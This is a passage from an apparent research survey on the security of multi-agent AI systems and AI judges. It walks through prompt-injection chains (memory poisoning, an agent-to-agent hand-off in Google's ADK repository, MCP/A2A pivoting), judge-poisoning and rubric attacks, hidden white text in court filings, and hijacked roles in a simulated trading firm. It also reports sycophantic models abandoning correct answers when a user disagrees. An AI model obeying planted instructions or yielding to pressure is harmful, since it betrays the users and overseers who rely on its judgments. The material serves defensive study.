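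*Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* is a set of demonstrations from July 2025 by the security company Trail of Bits. They use Google's toolkit for building agents, the Agent Development Kit (ADK). Trail of Bits built a small system in which an orchestrator can call a web-browsing agent and a code-running agent. Using a different framework from Triedman and colleagues, the simplest demonstration reproduces their attack, in which a hostile web page gets the system to run the attacker's code.

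Three of the other demonstrations show how planted text can acquire a more trusted source:

- A hostile page leads the browsing agent to save a "user preference" for sending any code it finds to the code-running agent. The agent later reads this in its memory as something its user wanted, and an otherwise ordinary page with code on it sets off the attack.
- The attacker puts the instruction in a web address instead of on the page. A security check that reads only web content misses it.
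- The code-running agent creates a web page, which the browsing agent then visits. One agent's output reaches the other as if it came from the web, and the page plants a false preference.

The attack required the user to open a hostile page or address and the system to include an agent that could run code. Trail of Bits gives no success rates and reports no reply from Google. Trail of Bits built these systems to demonstrate attacks, so they show what is possible with ADK rather than how often developers build systems this exposed.

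### A comment that summoned a more powerful agent

A more realistic case involved agents that Google used to help maintain ADK's public code repository on GitHub. The security company Pillar Security published an attack on these agents on 3 August 2026. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two groups of them. Anyone could get a low-privilege agent to read their text by proposing a code change, but only trusted people could start a more powerful agent, by posting a comment that began with its name.

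The attack used the first agent to start the second:

1. An outsider proposes a code change and plants text in the description.
2. A triage agent reads the description. The planted text presents a hand-off to the more powerful agent as a routine part of handling the change.
3. The triage agent posts a comment that names the more powerful agent and contains the outsider's instructions.
4. The repository's software checks whether the comment's author is a trusted collaborator.
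5. The author passes the check, because Google's developers had given the triage agent a collaborator's account. The more powerful agent starts and follows the comment.

The check in step 4 worked as designed. The comment did come from the triage agent's account, and that account did belong to a collaborator. A signature on the comment would also have been valid.

The model ignored the planted text until Lisichkin rewrote it to fit the repository's contributor guidelines, which the triage agent was instructed to follow. The more powerful agent had no limits on which commands it could run, so an attacker could use it to steal an access token that allowed its holder to edit other people's comments and submit reviews. The attacker could then rewrite a maintainer's comment and add an automated approval to make a harmful code change look as if it had passed review, though a person would still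 have had to merge it.

A few days after the first discovery, Google's developers added two agents with a similar weakness. One analysed problems that the public reported, and the other wrote a fix when a collaborator posted a certain command. Planted text could lead the first agent to post that command, again from a collaborator's account. The second agent was allowed to run only two programs, but one of them, git, can start other programs. An attacker could use git to steal the triage agent's token and a key to Google's cloud services. Lisichkin could not establish whether the token would have let an attacker change the main code directly.

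Google accepted both reports in June. It declined to pay for the first because a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious change, but it credited the finding and strengthened the repository's protections. It had removed the new agents' workflows by 2 July and confirmed the second fix on 21 July. Google said that code from the repository goes through a further internal import and review before it reaches its own codebase.

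Pillar calls this the first real-world case of one agent being used to attack another in production. The vulnerable agents were in production, but Lisichkin tested the hand-off in a replica of the repository. The case shows that a large developer had deployed the weakness, but does not show that anyone used it to change Google's code.

### Trust across MCP and A2A

The agents in Google's repository communicated through GitHub comments, but developers increasingly use two standard protocols instead. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent use tools and data sources that a server offers. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets independent agents find each other and pass tasks between them. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant manager's agent that reads the stock list through MCP and arranges an order with suppliers' agents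 through A2A.

Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, argues that MCP systems rely on two assumptions that often fail. The application running the agent trusts the server to limit what its tools do. The server trusts that requests come from an authorised application that has checked its inputs. But a language model writes those requests, so planted text can change them.

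In April 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack that exploited the first assumption. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), a hostile MCP server offered a harmless-looking "fact of the day" tool and later changed the tool's description. The new description led the agent to send the user's WhatsApp history to the attacker through a genuine WhatsApp tool that the user had already approved.

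Syed, an independent researcher whose full name is Syed Anas Mohiuddin, is also concerned about attacks that cross from one protocol to the other. The June 2026 draft calls this protocol pivoting:

1. An agent that uses MCP reads a planted instruction.
2. The instruction leads it to call an MCP tool that can reach an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task to a second agent through A2A, and the second agent gives the task the trust it gives the first agent.
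4. The second agent deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

The draft presents this as a pattern for further analysis and doesn't report an experiment in which an attack completes all four steps. In October, a news article by Antipov (2026), *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, went further and reported that AI agents had learned to infect each other with commands through trusted MCP connections. According to the article, a receiving agent may check a request from a trusted internal component less strictly than input from outside.

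The flaws that Mohiuddin reported are narrower than that. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes fixes by Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software company Weaviate, a French government directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All five had MCP servers that sent web requests to addresses the caller chose without properly checking where they led. Someone who could steer an agent could therefore use the server to reach internal systems. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents, and only one checked addresses against an approved list.

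The flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that a malicious prompt could trigger the flaw. Google rated its severity at 8.0 out of 10 and marked known exploitation as "unreported".

Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no shared code would make this mistake independently, and the five fixes support that prediction. The flaws also make the second step of protocol pivoting credible, since planted text could make a vulnerable server contact an internal service. But none of them requires one agent to trust another, so they provide little evidence about the third step.

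A2A agents can also require those who contact them to authenticate. According to *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, each agent publishes an Agent Card that lists its capabilities and the authentication it requires. Version 1.0 added signatures to these cards, and KodeKloud, a training company, says they stop attackers from setting up fake agents under real agents' names. An agent can still sign a card that lists false capabilities. And when a genuine agent passes on a task planted by an outsider, authentication confirms the agent's identity but does not show who wrote the task.

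MCP's protections depend partly on how recently a developer updated a server. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not follow the current rules. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, points out that the July 2026 revision also leaves more of the enforcement to developers. Two systems that use MCP may therefore check quite different things.

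### Evidence from ordinary use

The agent-in-the-middle study, the Bedrock attacks, the Trail of Bits demonstrations and the attack on Google's agents are all proofs of concept, which show that an attack can work. But outsiders had already tested Google's triage agent in the live repository. Another researcher had made it post a harmless marker, and Pillar gave Google a log of further injection attempts. None of these sources reports actual harm to a victim.

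Attempts at indirect prompt injection seem to be becoming more common. SmarterArticles cites a report by the security company Check Point, which detected about five times as many in May 2026 as in March. In May, they made up nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. But a detection may be a failed attack or a false alarm, and the figures don't separate multi-agent systems from single agents.

The demonstrations also depended on conditions that many deployed systems won't meet. Unit 42 turned off Bedrock's filter, Trail of Bits gave its system an agent that could run code, and Google's developers had given a public-facing agent a collaborator's account. Researchers choose systems where they expect to find vulnerabilities, so their successes don't show how often attacks would work on systems in general. Reid and colleagues found that coordinated agents are still rare in business, which limits how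 many organisations could have suffered such an attack.

Consumer products may change that. *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (Hylak, 2026) describes a user who in September had their personal agent ask their sister's agent for her Netflix code. The sister's agent had to decide whose request it was and whether the sister would want to grant it, even though nobody was attacking anyone.

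The lack of reported losses is also weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ordinary break-ins. A stolen password may show up as a login from an unfamiliar place. If someone had used the attack on Google's repository, the log would have contained a comment from the triage agent's usual account, followed by the normal start of another agent. To recognise the attack, an investigator would have had to trace the comment back to the text the triage agent had just read.

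## How the parties can sway an agent that judges between them

The attack on Google's triage agent would have failed if the agent had never read what outsiders wrote. A judge can't use that defense because it has to read what the parties write. Each party writes to influence the judge's decision, so influence alone isn't a sign of an attack. Developers have to decide which kinds of influence a judge should allow.

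### Three kinds of influence

A party can influence the judge in the simulated court in three ways:

- An argument on the merits gives the judge a reason that bears on the case. The defendant might point out that its office was closed on the day it supposedly signed for the shipment.
- Skilled advocacy can move the decision further than the reasons justify. With the same closed office and the same records, a fluent advocate might win where a clumsy one would lose.
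- A hidden instruction gives no reason at all. It tells the model that plays the judge what to decide, and the party puts it where people are unlikely to see it.

*AFL-Law*, a set of tests for legal AI, uses the term "counterfactual legal invariance" for the ideal that a verdict should stay the same when only legally irrelevant features of the presentation change. An argument on the merits can still change the verdict, but fluency and hidden instructions should not.

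The rule is hard to enforce because almost every legal argument ends by asking the judge to rule for one side. A filter can't delete every such request, and an instruction to rule for the plaintiff looks much more like ordinary legal argument than an instruction to email a password does.

False citations cause a different problem, because an invented precedent looks like an argument on the merits. According to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026), there have been dozens of stories about lawyers who filed AI-generated material, mostly with fake case citations. A judge could catch fake citations by looking up each case in a source that the parties don't control. The judge in the simulated court has no such source, so it would have to rely on the other side to object.

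### Measuring persuadability

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured persuadability, which is how far a judge's decision depends on who argues each side. They kept the case the same and changed the advocates, to separate the advocates' influence from that of the case.

Suppose two advocates argue against each other in $n$ hearings and win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of them. The judge's pairwise persuadability is

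$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

Each advocate argues a randomly chosen side, so the strength of the case should favour neither in the long run. $p_2$ is the more successful advocate's win rate minus 0.5, so it is 0 if both win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins.

Population persuadability extends this to a whole group of advocates. It adds up the differences for every pair and divides by twice the total number of hearings:

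$$p_{\text{pop}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{pairs}} |m_1 - m_2|}{2\,n_{\text{pop}}}$$

Here is an invented example with three advocates and 100 hearings for each pair:

| Pair | Wins | Pairwise persuadability |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70 to 30 | 40 / 200 = 0.20 |
| A against C | 85 to 15 | 70 / 200 = 0.35 |
| B against C | 60 to 40 | 20 / 200 = 0.10 |
| All pairs | | 130 / 600 = 0.22 |

On average, the more successful advocate in a pair won about 72% of the time. The largest pairwise value, 0.35, came from pairing the best advocate with the worst.

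Even a judge that ignored the arguments would rarely score exactly zero, because the measure counts a lead for either advocate. With 100 hearings per pair, chance alone would produce a score of about 0.04. Persuadability also depends on the advocates, because even a very impressionable judge would seem hard to persuade if all of them were equally good.

### Fifteen cases that divided real judges

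Suttle and Lillis wanted cases with no obvious right answer, so they chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented. Five came from the US Courts of Appeals, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court. OpenAI's o1 model summarised the facts and the central legal question of each case.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, 1,200 in all. Their instructions required them to be honest and faithful to the facts, so the experiment concerns skilled advocacy rather than cheating.

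Suttle and Lillis tested 20 judging set-ups, which included large and small models with different amounts of reasoning. In each test, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named the winner. All the set-ups judged the same combinations of cases and arguments, and together they made about 24,000 decisions.

Every judge was persuadable to a statistically significant degree. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate in a pair won 58% to 71% of the time on average. (The 71% is slightly too high, since the largest population persuadability in the results, 0.2008, corresponds to 70%.) In each judge's most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won 63% to just over 90% of the time.

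The large commercial models were less persuadable than most of the others. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 judged, the stronger advocate won roughly 60% to 63% of the time on average. But in the most lopsided pairings it still won 66% to 79% of the time, so a party with a much weaker advocate was at a serious disadvantage even with these judges.

A judge may get a low score because it has formed its own view of the law and kept to it, or because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one and decides almost at random. Suttle and Lillis ran two more tests to find out which.

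### Argument order and hearings with one side

In the first of these tests, Suttle and Lillis repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. In the second, they removed one advocate. Each judge decided a case from the facts alone, then read an argument by GPT-5.1 for the side it had ruled against. In one version, the judge had no record of its earlier decision. In the other, the argument arrived as a user's reply to that decision.

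The table shows results for seven of the 20 set-ups. The first two columns come from the main experiment, in which the advocates saw only the facts and the legal question.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Win rate in the most lopsided pairing | Winner changed when order reversed | Judge changed its decision after one argument: starting afresh / shown its earlier decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
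| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60.3% | 73.3% | 18.1% | 11% / 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 61.0% | 67.2% | 11.2% | 7% / 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 60.8% | 72.4% | 17.2% | 17% / 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 68.5% | 89.7% | 16.4% | 76% / 59% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, more reasoning | 67.0% | 81.9% | 21.6% | 44% / 75% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 61.7% | 71.6% | 35.4% | 75% / 90% |
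| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58.9% | 63.1% | 57.8% | 82% / 77% |

GPT-5-nano was the hardest judge to persuade in the main experiment, yet reversing the order changed its decision more often than not, and a single advocate usually changed it too. It seems to have resisted the stronger advocate only because it couldn't tell which was stronger. A developer who chose a judge only for being hard to persuade could have picked the worst model in the study. The large commercial models were also hard to persuade when they started afresh with one advocate, which suggests that they had views of their own.

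Some judges consistently favoured one party based on the order in which they read about the two. Mistral Small chose the party it read about second 65% of the time. Suttle and Lillis count eight set-ups with a significant order preference, but their table supports only seven, five of which favoured the second party. A party could gain an advantage with such a judge just by controlling when it files.

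The order may not matter much for the steadiest models. GPT-5.1 with low reasoning changed its decision in 14% of reversed trials. But without any arguments, it gave its most common answer to a case only 89% of the time, so two identical runs would disagree in 11% to 20% of cases. Ordinary variation between runs could therefore explain the whole effect for that model, but not for GPT-5-nano.

The Claude models responded very differently to the two versions of the one-advocate test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of cases when it started afresh, and in 55% when it could see that it had already decided and that someone disagreed. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which training for helpfulness can produce. Two competing advocates largely cancel this tendency because there is no single user to agree with.

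This matters if one party can contact the judge without the other. If the judge in the simulated court shared a draft ruling and only the prosecutor replied, the prosecutor's message would arrive as an objection to a decision the judge had already made, which is when the Claude models were most likely to give way.

*Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* found a more extreme case. One legal language model ranked second-safest on a standard robustness test that gives extra weight to pressure from people who claim authority, but it kept its answer on fewer than 7% of items under repeated pressure. It gave up most of its correct answers when someone simply disagreed, before anyone claimed to be a lawyer.

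### Better law or better writing

An advocate might win more often because it finds better legal points, which a judge should consider, or because it presents the same points more skilfully. Suttle and Lillis tried several ways to separate these explanations.

The researchers gave the advocates a summary of the arguments the lawyers made in the real case. If stronger advocates won mainly because they found better points, the summary should have narrowed the gap between strong and weak advocates. The gap narrowed slightly for most judges, but the change was never statistically significant.

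In a more direct test, two advocates, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, each argued against a copy of itself, and only one copy had the summary. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge. Its win rate ranged from 51% to 68%, so better legal content seems to help, though usually not by much. The summary helped GPT-4o more, which would make sense if the weaker advocate had been missing good points.

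Persuadability was also higher for the US cases than for the Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. Models probably know more US law than Irish law, so if legal content matters, judges should respond more to an advocate's quality in US cases. But there were only five cases from each country, and the difference might be due to the particular cases.

Two law graduates then compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the argument in each pair that they thought was more likely to persuade a judge. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it lowest. This suggests that the model judges responded to something the graduates didn't consider important. The evidence is weak because the graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs.

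Individual models also have biases that a party could exploit. The side that made more separate arguments won 55% to 59% of the time when Qwen3 models judged, but only 43% to 45% of the time when Gemini 3 Pro did. A party that knew which model was judging could use that to decide whether to add weak arguments or leave them out. It could also run its own copy of the model, try many drafts on it, and file the one that won most often. Suttle and Lillis didn't test this, and their advocates couldn't practise on the judge, so their results may understate what a determined party could achieve.

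### Why a judge should still be open to persuasion

Suttle and Lillis argue that a judge who cannot be persuaded is a bad judge, even though a judge who ignored the advocates and decided from the facts would be the safest by these measures. Parties have a right to be heard, and a hearing is pointless if nothing they say could change the result. Hearing both sides can also improve the decision, because an advocate may raise a point that the judge would have missed. Equally, a judge who always agrees with the most convincing advocate lets the parties make the decision.

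Suttle and Lillis therefore leave open how persuadable a judge should be. They regard this as a political question that depends partly on how a society wants its courts to treat people who can't argue well for themselves.

Suttle and Lillis's choice of cases makes it hard to say how much of the advocates' influence was excessive. Experienced judges had disagreed about all 15, so when a stronger advocate changed the result, the new decision wasn't necessarily worse. An advocate's skill might matter much less in easy cases, and most disputes in an ordinary court are probably easier than a split appeal. They also didn't test human judges on the same arguments. Human judges respond to good advocates too, so the results don't show that models are easier to sway.

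The results on order are easier to criticise, because a party may deserve to win for arguing better but not for being named second.

### Misconduct that judges overlook

A judge also needs to notice when an advocate behaves improperly. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) simulated the questions that US Supreme Court justices ask during oral argument, as practice for lawyers. It also directly tested whether the simulated justices object to misconduct, which the courtroom simulators built for training and prediction did not.

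The researchers used GPT-4o to write 150 improper statements for an advocate to make in the middle of a real argument:

- In 50, the advocate was disrespectful to the court.
- In 50, the advocate provoked a justice with a political remark that contradicted the justice's known views.
- In 50, the advocate conceded much of their own case and argued for the other side.

Eight simulators based on five models then responded as the justice, and another model classified whether each response challenged the advocate. Even the best simulators challenged disrespect less than 40% of the time. They challenged the political provocations and the changes of side less than 10% of the time, and only the versions based on Gemini 2.5 Pro did so to any meaningful extent.

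The simulated justices asked questions that were more adversarial in tone than those of real justices, and the best simulators caught more than 80% of the examples for seven of the ten types of logical flaw tested. But the simulated justices could attack an argument without noticing that the person making it had changed sides.

For the simulated court, the changes of side matter most. An attacker who controlled the defendant's agent could make it concede the case, and the judge might continue as if nothing had happened. The test of disrespect is less revealing, because a justice could reasonably ignore a rude joke and return to the law. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues also don't say how often real justices would object to the same statements, and the models they tested are now old.

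### Instructions aimed at the model

Researchers have mostly studied attacks on model judges outside the law. Developers use language models to grade answers, compare products of other models and flag unsafe text, and the people whose work is under review have an obvious reason to cheat. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, surveyed this research and selected 45 papers from 863. The attacks they describe differ mainly in what the attacker controls:

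| What the attacker controls | How the attack works | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's training data | Poisoned examples teach the judge to favour text that contains a secret trigger | Poisoning 1% of the data roughly tripled the attacker's score |
| The judge's marking guide | Small edits change the judge's preferences but leave its results on standard tests intact | Accuracy fell by up to 9.5% on helpfulness and 27.9% on harmlessness |
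| The text under judgment | Planted instructions ask for a favourable result | Average success rates ranged from 27% to 99%, depending on the method and the model |
| Small details of that text | Odd characters or stock phrases disrupt the judgment without giving an instruction | Some judges accepted empty answers as correct up to 80% to 90% of the time |

A party in the simulated court controls only its own text. The writer of the judge's profile could use the marking-guide attack, and the supplier of the judge's model could have poisoned its training data. The marking-guide attack is hard to detect by reading the guide, because independent evaluators rated the biased guides higher than the originals.

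In tests by Maloyan and Namiot, which the survey describes, planted instructions worked better on open models than on the leading commercial ones. Average success rates were 50% to 68% on open models and 27% to 44% on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Attacks through the judge's own instructions had success rates about 15 percentage points higher than attacks through the submitted text, which is one reason to deny parties access to the judge's profile.

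Shi and colleagues automated the search for text that sways a judge. Their attacker submits one of several answers and can't see the others, so it invents stand-ins for them. A program searches for a string that makes the judge choose the attacker's answer wherever that answer appears in the list. The attack succeeded 89% to 99% of the time on open models. Strings developed on a small Llama 3 model also worked 88% of the time on Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% of the time on GPT-4, so an attacker could prepare the text without access to the judge.

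Raina and colleagues found that a phrase of about four words could push a text's score to the maximum when the judge scored that text alone, but the same approach was less effective when the judge compared two texts. Shi and colleagues overcame this resistance by designing the string for comparisons.

Attacks with stock phrases contain no instruction for a model to refuse. Zhao and colleagues tested judges that check whether an answer is correct, and found that a punctuation mark alone, or a phrase that usually introduces reasoning, could pass. The judges seem to have solved the problem themselves and then approved their own solution instead of checking the one submitted. Larger models did this more often.

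Li and colleagues tested 15 attacks and found that changing a judge's prompt template could alter its resistance by up to 40 percentage points. They also attacked Alibaba's commercial judging service. Its defences stopped the usual methods, but combining optimised text with a long irrelevant passage raised the average component score from about 1.5 to over 6.

These figures don't predict how often a hidden instruction would win a lawsuit. Most of the judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and they were grading short texts, not weighing evidence. Judges were much easier to manipulate on tasks such as translation than on mathematics, and legal judgment might resemble either. Newer models seldom follow ordinary planted instructions, but they may find it harder to recognise a planted request for a favourable ruling. According to Techdirt, when lawyers tried hidden text on various models, some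 models quickly pointed it out and others didn't.

### Hidden text in two real courts

Parties have already tried this in real courts. In the Connecticut case *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a man without a lawyer was suing a company that runs weight-loss clinics. After the court refused his request to declare the company in default, he filed another motion for default on 24 July 2026 that contained white text on a white background. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that the text was 3 points in size, far smaller than ordinary print.

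The hidden text told any AI model that read the document to agree with it and to help reverse the earlier refusal. It appeared near the beginning and again at the end. A second filing that day contained a shorter version.

Judge Walter Spader found the tiny text without any AI. According to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court*, he was reading the case file on paper, noticed odd stretches of blank space in some of the plaintiff's documents, and looked more closely.

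On 31 July, the judge ordered the plaintiff to explain why he shouldn't face a sanction, and warned him about hidden text. The plaintiff then hid more text, which contained jokes and a link to a video but no instructions to a model. At the hearing on 4 August, he said that, as a dutiful citizen, he had been auditing the court's use of AI, and that the later messages were a joke.

The judge rejected the explanation in a decision of 6 August and called the conduct "serious litigation abuse". He withdrew the plaintiff's right to file electronically, so the plaintiff must submit all future documents on paper to the clerk's office. The plaintiff kept his case and his access to the court. The sanction also prevents him from hiding white text in his filings, since it leaves no mark on white paper and a scan would contain only what a person can see.

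Spader found no earlier US decision on such conduct. His closest precedent came from the Third Labour Court of Parauapebas, in Brazil, where lawyers had hidden instructions in a filing earlier in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* describes what appears to be the same case. The hidden text called for only superficial legal scrutiny. The court's AI system flagged it, and the lawyers were fined about $16,000.

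In Brazil, an AI system read the filing and reported the hidden text, but in Connecticut a person found it, so the Connecticut case doesn't show whether a model would have obeyed. The judge may not have been the only target. Opposing lawyers increasingly use AI to summarise the documents they receive, and Harris Beach Murtha points out that the instruction was addressed to any model that read the document, including one used by the defence.

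Hidden text can probably do damage most easily through a summary. A year before the Connecticut case, Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, warned that hidden text could bias a summary that a court's software prepares, without the judge ever seeing the instruction. The clerk in the simulated court is in the same position as that software, and its summary would not show the judge the blank space where the text was hidden.

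Two detected attempts are weak evidence of how many others there have been, because a hidden instruction that worked would produce a summary or ruling that favoured one party, just as a good argument does.

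## What one hostile agent can do from each role

An attacker who already controls one of the agents doesn't have to influence it through text hidden in a filing, so the damage depends on what that agent may do and which other agents rely on it. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this attacker a member adversary. They point out that the danger comes from both the agent's connections and whatever authority the attacker can reach through the agent.

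### A trading firm attacked one role at a time

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacks a simulated trading firm. Analysts read prices, news and social media posts. An optimistic researcher and a pessimistic one debate the analysts' reports. A trader then proposes whether to buy, sell or hold, and a risk manager makes the final decision.

The agents ran on GPT-4.1 models and traded no real money. They made one decision per day on each of five assets (Bitcoin and four technology stocks) over 61 trading days in early 2026, or 305 decisions in all. The attacker tried to make the system buy in some runs and sell in others.

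Let $d_i^{\text{clean}}$ be decision $i$ without an attack, $d_i^{\text{atk}}$ the same decision under attack, and $t_i$ the attacker's target. The attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{i : d_i^{\text{clean}} \neq t_i \text{ and } d_i^{\text{atk}} = t_i\}}{\#\{i : d_i^{\text{clean}} \neq t_i\}}$$

The formula counts only decisions the attacker could change. Without an attack, the system bought 122 times, held 103 times and sold 80 times. An attacker who wants it to buy could therefore change 183 decisions. If the formula counted every purchase among all 305 decisions, an attacker who did nothing would score 40%.

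Under the formula, a change that an ordinary rerun would have produced by chance still counts as an effect of the attack. When Na and colleagues repeated their GPT-4.1 experiments on 50 of the decisions, success rates differed by an average of 4.2 percentage points between repeats, so small gaps between attacks are weak evidence that one works better than another.

| Role under attack | What the attacker did | Success when the target was to sell | Success when the target was to buy |
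|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | Replaced 10% of the articles with fabricated ones | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Social media analyst | Added instructions to 10% of the posts | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Researcher | Told one researcher to argue for the target whatever the data showed | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Trader | Told it to do the opposite of what the analysis suggested | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Risk manager | Added a false order from a superior that suspended the risk rules | 95.5% | 98.9% |

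An earlier study, *Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems*, tested the same kinds of attack using six technology stocks and also found weaknesses in every role.

### Why the results do not rank the roles

Na and colleagues attacked the roles in different ways and with different levels of access, so they reject the conclusion that risk managers are the weakest agents and traders the strongest. The analysts were honest agents reading text that an outsider had planted. The researcher and the trader had hostile profiles. The risk manager kept its own profile, but the attacker could write directly into its input.

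The attacks also had different goals. The false order specified which decision the risk manager should make. The hijacked trader had to reverse whatever the system would otherwise have done, so it had nothing to reverse on days when the system would have held. Na and colleagues left those days out, so the trader's 13.8% is based on only 80 decisions.

To rank the roles, researchers would have to try the same attack on each one. Even then, an attacker who targets the risk manager would have an advantage unrelated to how easily it is fooled, because no other agent reviews its decision. The attacker can win even if the analysts, researchers and trader all do honest work. The trader acts one step earlier, so an honest risk manager may have rejected many of the trader's proposals. Na and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it.

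Fabricating more news did not make up for a weaker role. When the attacker fabricated 80% of the news instead of 10%, the success rate for buying rose from 19.1% to 30.6%, still far below the rate for the risk manager.

Yang and colleagues recommend testing whether the attack still works without interaction between agents, which would help to interpret the 98.9%. The same false order might fool a risk manager that worked alone. If so, the figure reflects an ordinary weakness in one model, made much more serious by giving that model the final decision.

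The trading system makes this worse because the same agent enforces the safety limits and makes the final decision. A single false order switched off the limits and placed the trade.

### Majority votes and single deciders

Na and colleagues then simplified the firm to three analysts, who covered the market, social media and news, and connected them in four ways:

- In the voting system, the analysts' majority decided.
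- In the centralised system, one agent read all three reports and decided.
- In the linear system, the analysts worked in sequence before the final decision.
- In the hybrid system, each analyst revised its report after reading the others', and a final step combined the results.

The table shows success rates on GPT-4.1 for two of the attacks. The hijacked market analyst had instructions to reach the attacker's conclusion.

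| Attack and target | Voting | Hybrid | Linear | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked market analyst, sell | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.0% | 55.7% |
| Hijacked market analyst, buy | 9.5% | 45.1% | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| Fabricated news, sell | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Fabricated news, buy | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |

Voting was the safest arrangement in three of these rows and the least safe in the last. The difference comes from how the honest analysts would have voted. On 44.6% of the days when the attacker could turn the decision into a purchase, at least one honest analyst already wanted to buy, so one corrupted vote completed a majority of two out of three. When the attacker corrupted two analysts with fabricated news, the success rate rose to 68.7%.

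A vote therefore protects a group best when its honest members agree. If they are split, one hostile member can decide the result.

The pattern was much less regular on Qwen3 models. The hybrid system was the weakest against fabricated news intended to prompt a sale (29.0%, compared with 16.7% for the centralised system), possibly because honest analysts copied the false story into their revised reports. Na and colleagues devised a score based on the assumptions that each extra stage of combining reports dilutes an attack and that a vote removes it entirely. The score correlated strongly with average success (0.85 on GPT-4.1 and 0.88 on Qwen3), but those averages cover only four arrangements. Across individual runs, the correlation was 0.18.

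Dividing the work among agents still helped. Attacks aimed at a purchase succeeded 70.2% of the time against a single GPT-4.1 agent, compared with 29.1% to 48.1% against the four multi-agent arrangements. On Qwen3, the rates were 87.9% for the single agent and 60.1% to 82.2% for the multi-agent arrangements.

### Changed decisions and lost money

A changed decision often lost no money. Na and colleagues replayed the attacks on the original trading firm with a simulated portfolio of $100,000, changing one day's decision at a time. The figures below are averages across the attacks that aimed at buying and those that aimed at selling.

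| Role under attack | Success rate | Average change in final value per attempt | Median change per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 47.6% | −$60 | $0 |
| Risk manager | 97.2% | −$43 | $0 |
| Social media analyst | 26.9% | −$30 | $0 |
| News analyst | 20.5% | +$4 | $0 |
| Trader | 15.9% | +$40 | −$85 |

The simulated portfolio was always either fully invested in an asset or entirely in cash, so an order to buy had no effect if it was already invested, and an order to sell had no effect if it held cash. When the attack caused a trade, the price could move either way afterwards. The hijacked trader made money on average because a few of its changed decisions happened to be very profitable.

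These averages don't measure how much a skilled thief could steal, because the simulated attacker pushed for the same target every day. A real attacker could wait for a day when a false decision would be profitable.

Attacks that lasted the whole period did more damage, and they hurt the best performer most. Without an attack, the voting system on GPT-4.1 beat buying and keeping the same assets by 12.3 percentage points. Fabricated news that favoured buying removed 12.0 points of that lead. The voting system had chosen to hold on 293 of 305 occasions, so its lead probably came from staying out of falling assets, and false votes to buy put it back into them. The centralised system led by 5.4 points and lost 4.0 of them.

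### How one immovable agent shifts a group

The analysts in the voting system cast their votes without discussion. When agents talk for several rounds before voting, a hostile agent can also sway how the honest agents vote. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) describes this process with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to explain how people in a group influence each other's opinions.

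In research announced in idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), the attacker takes part in the discussion, defends a wrong answer and never gives way, without using planted instructions. Abedini says that such an agent "neither takes control of the other agents nor changes their instructions".

In the model, agent $i$ starts with an opinion $s_i$ and holds opinion $b_i(t)$ after round $t$. It updates its opinion as follows:

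$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Big]$$

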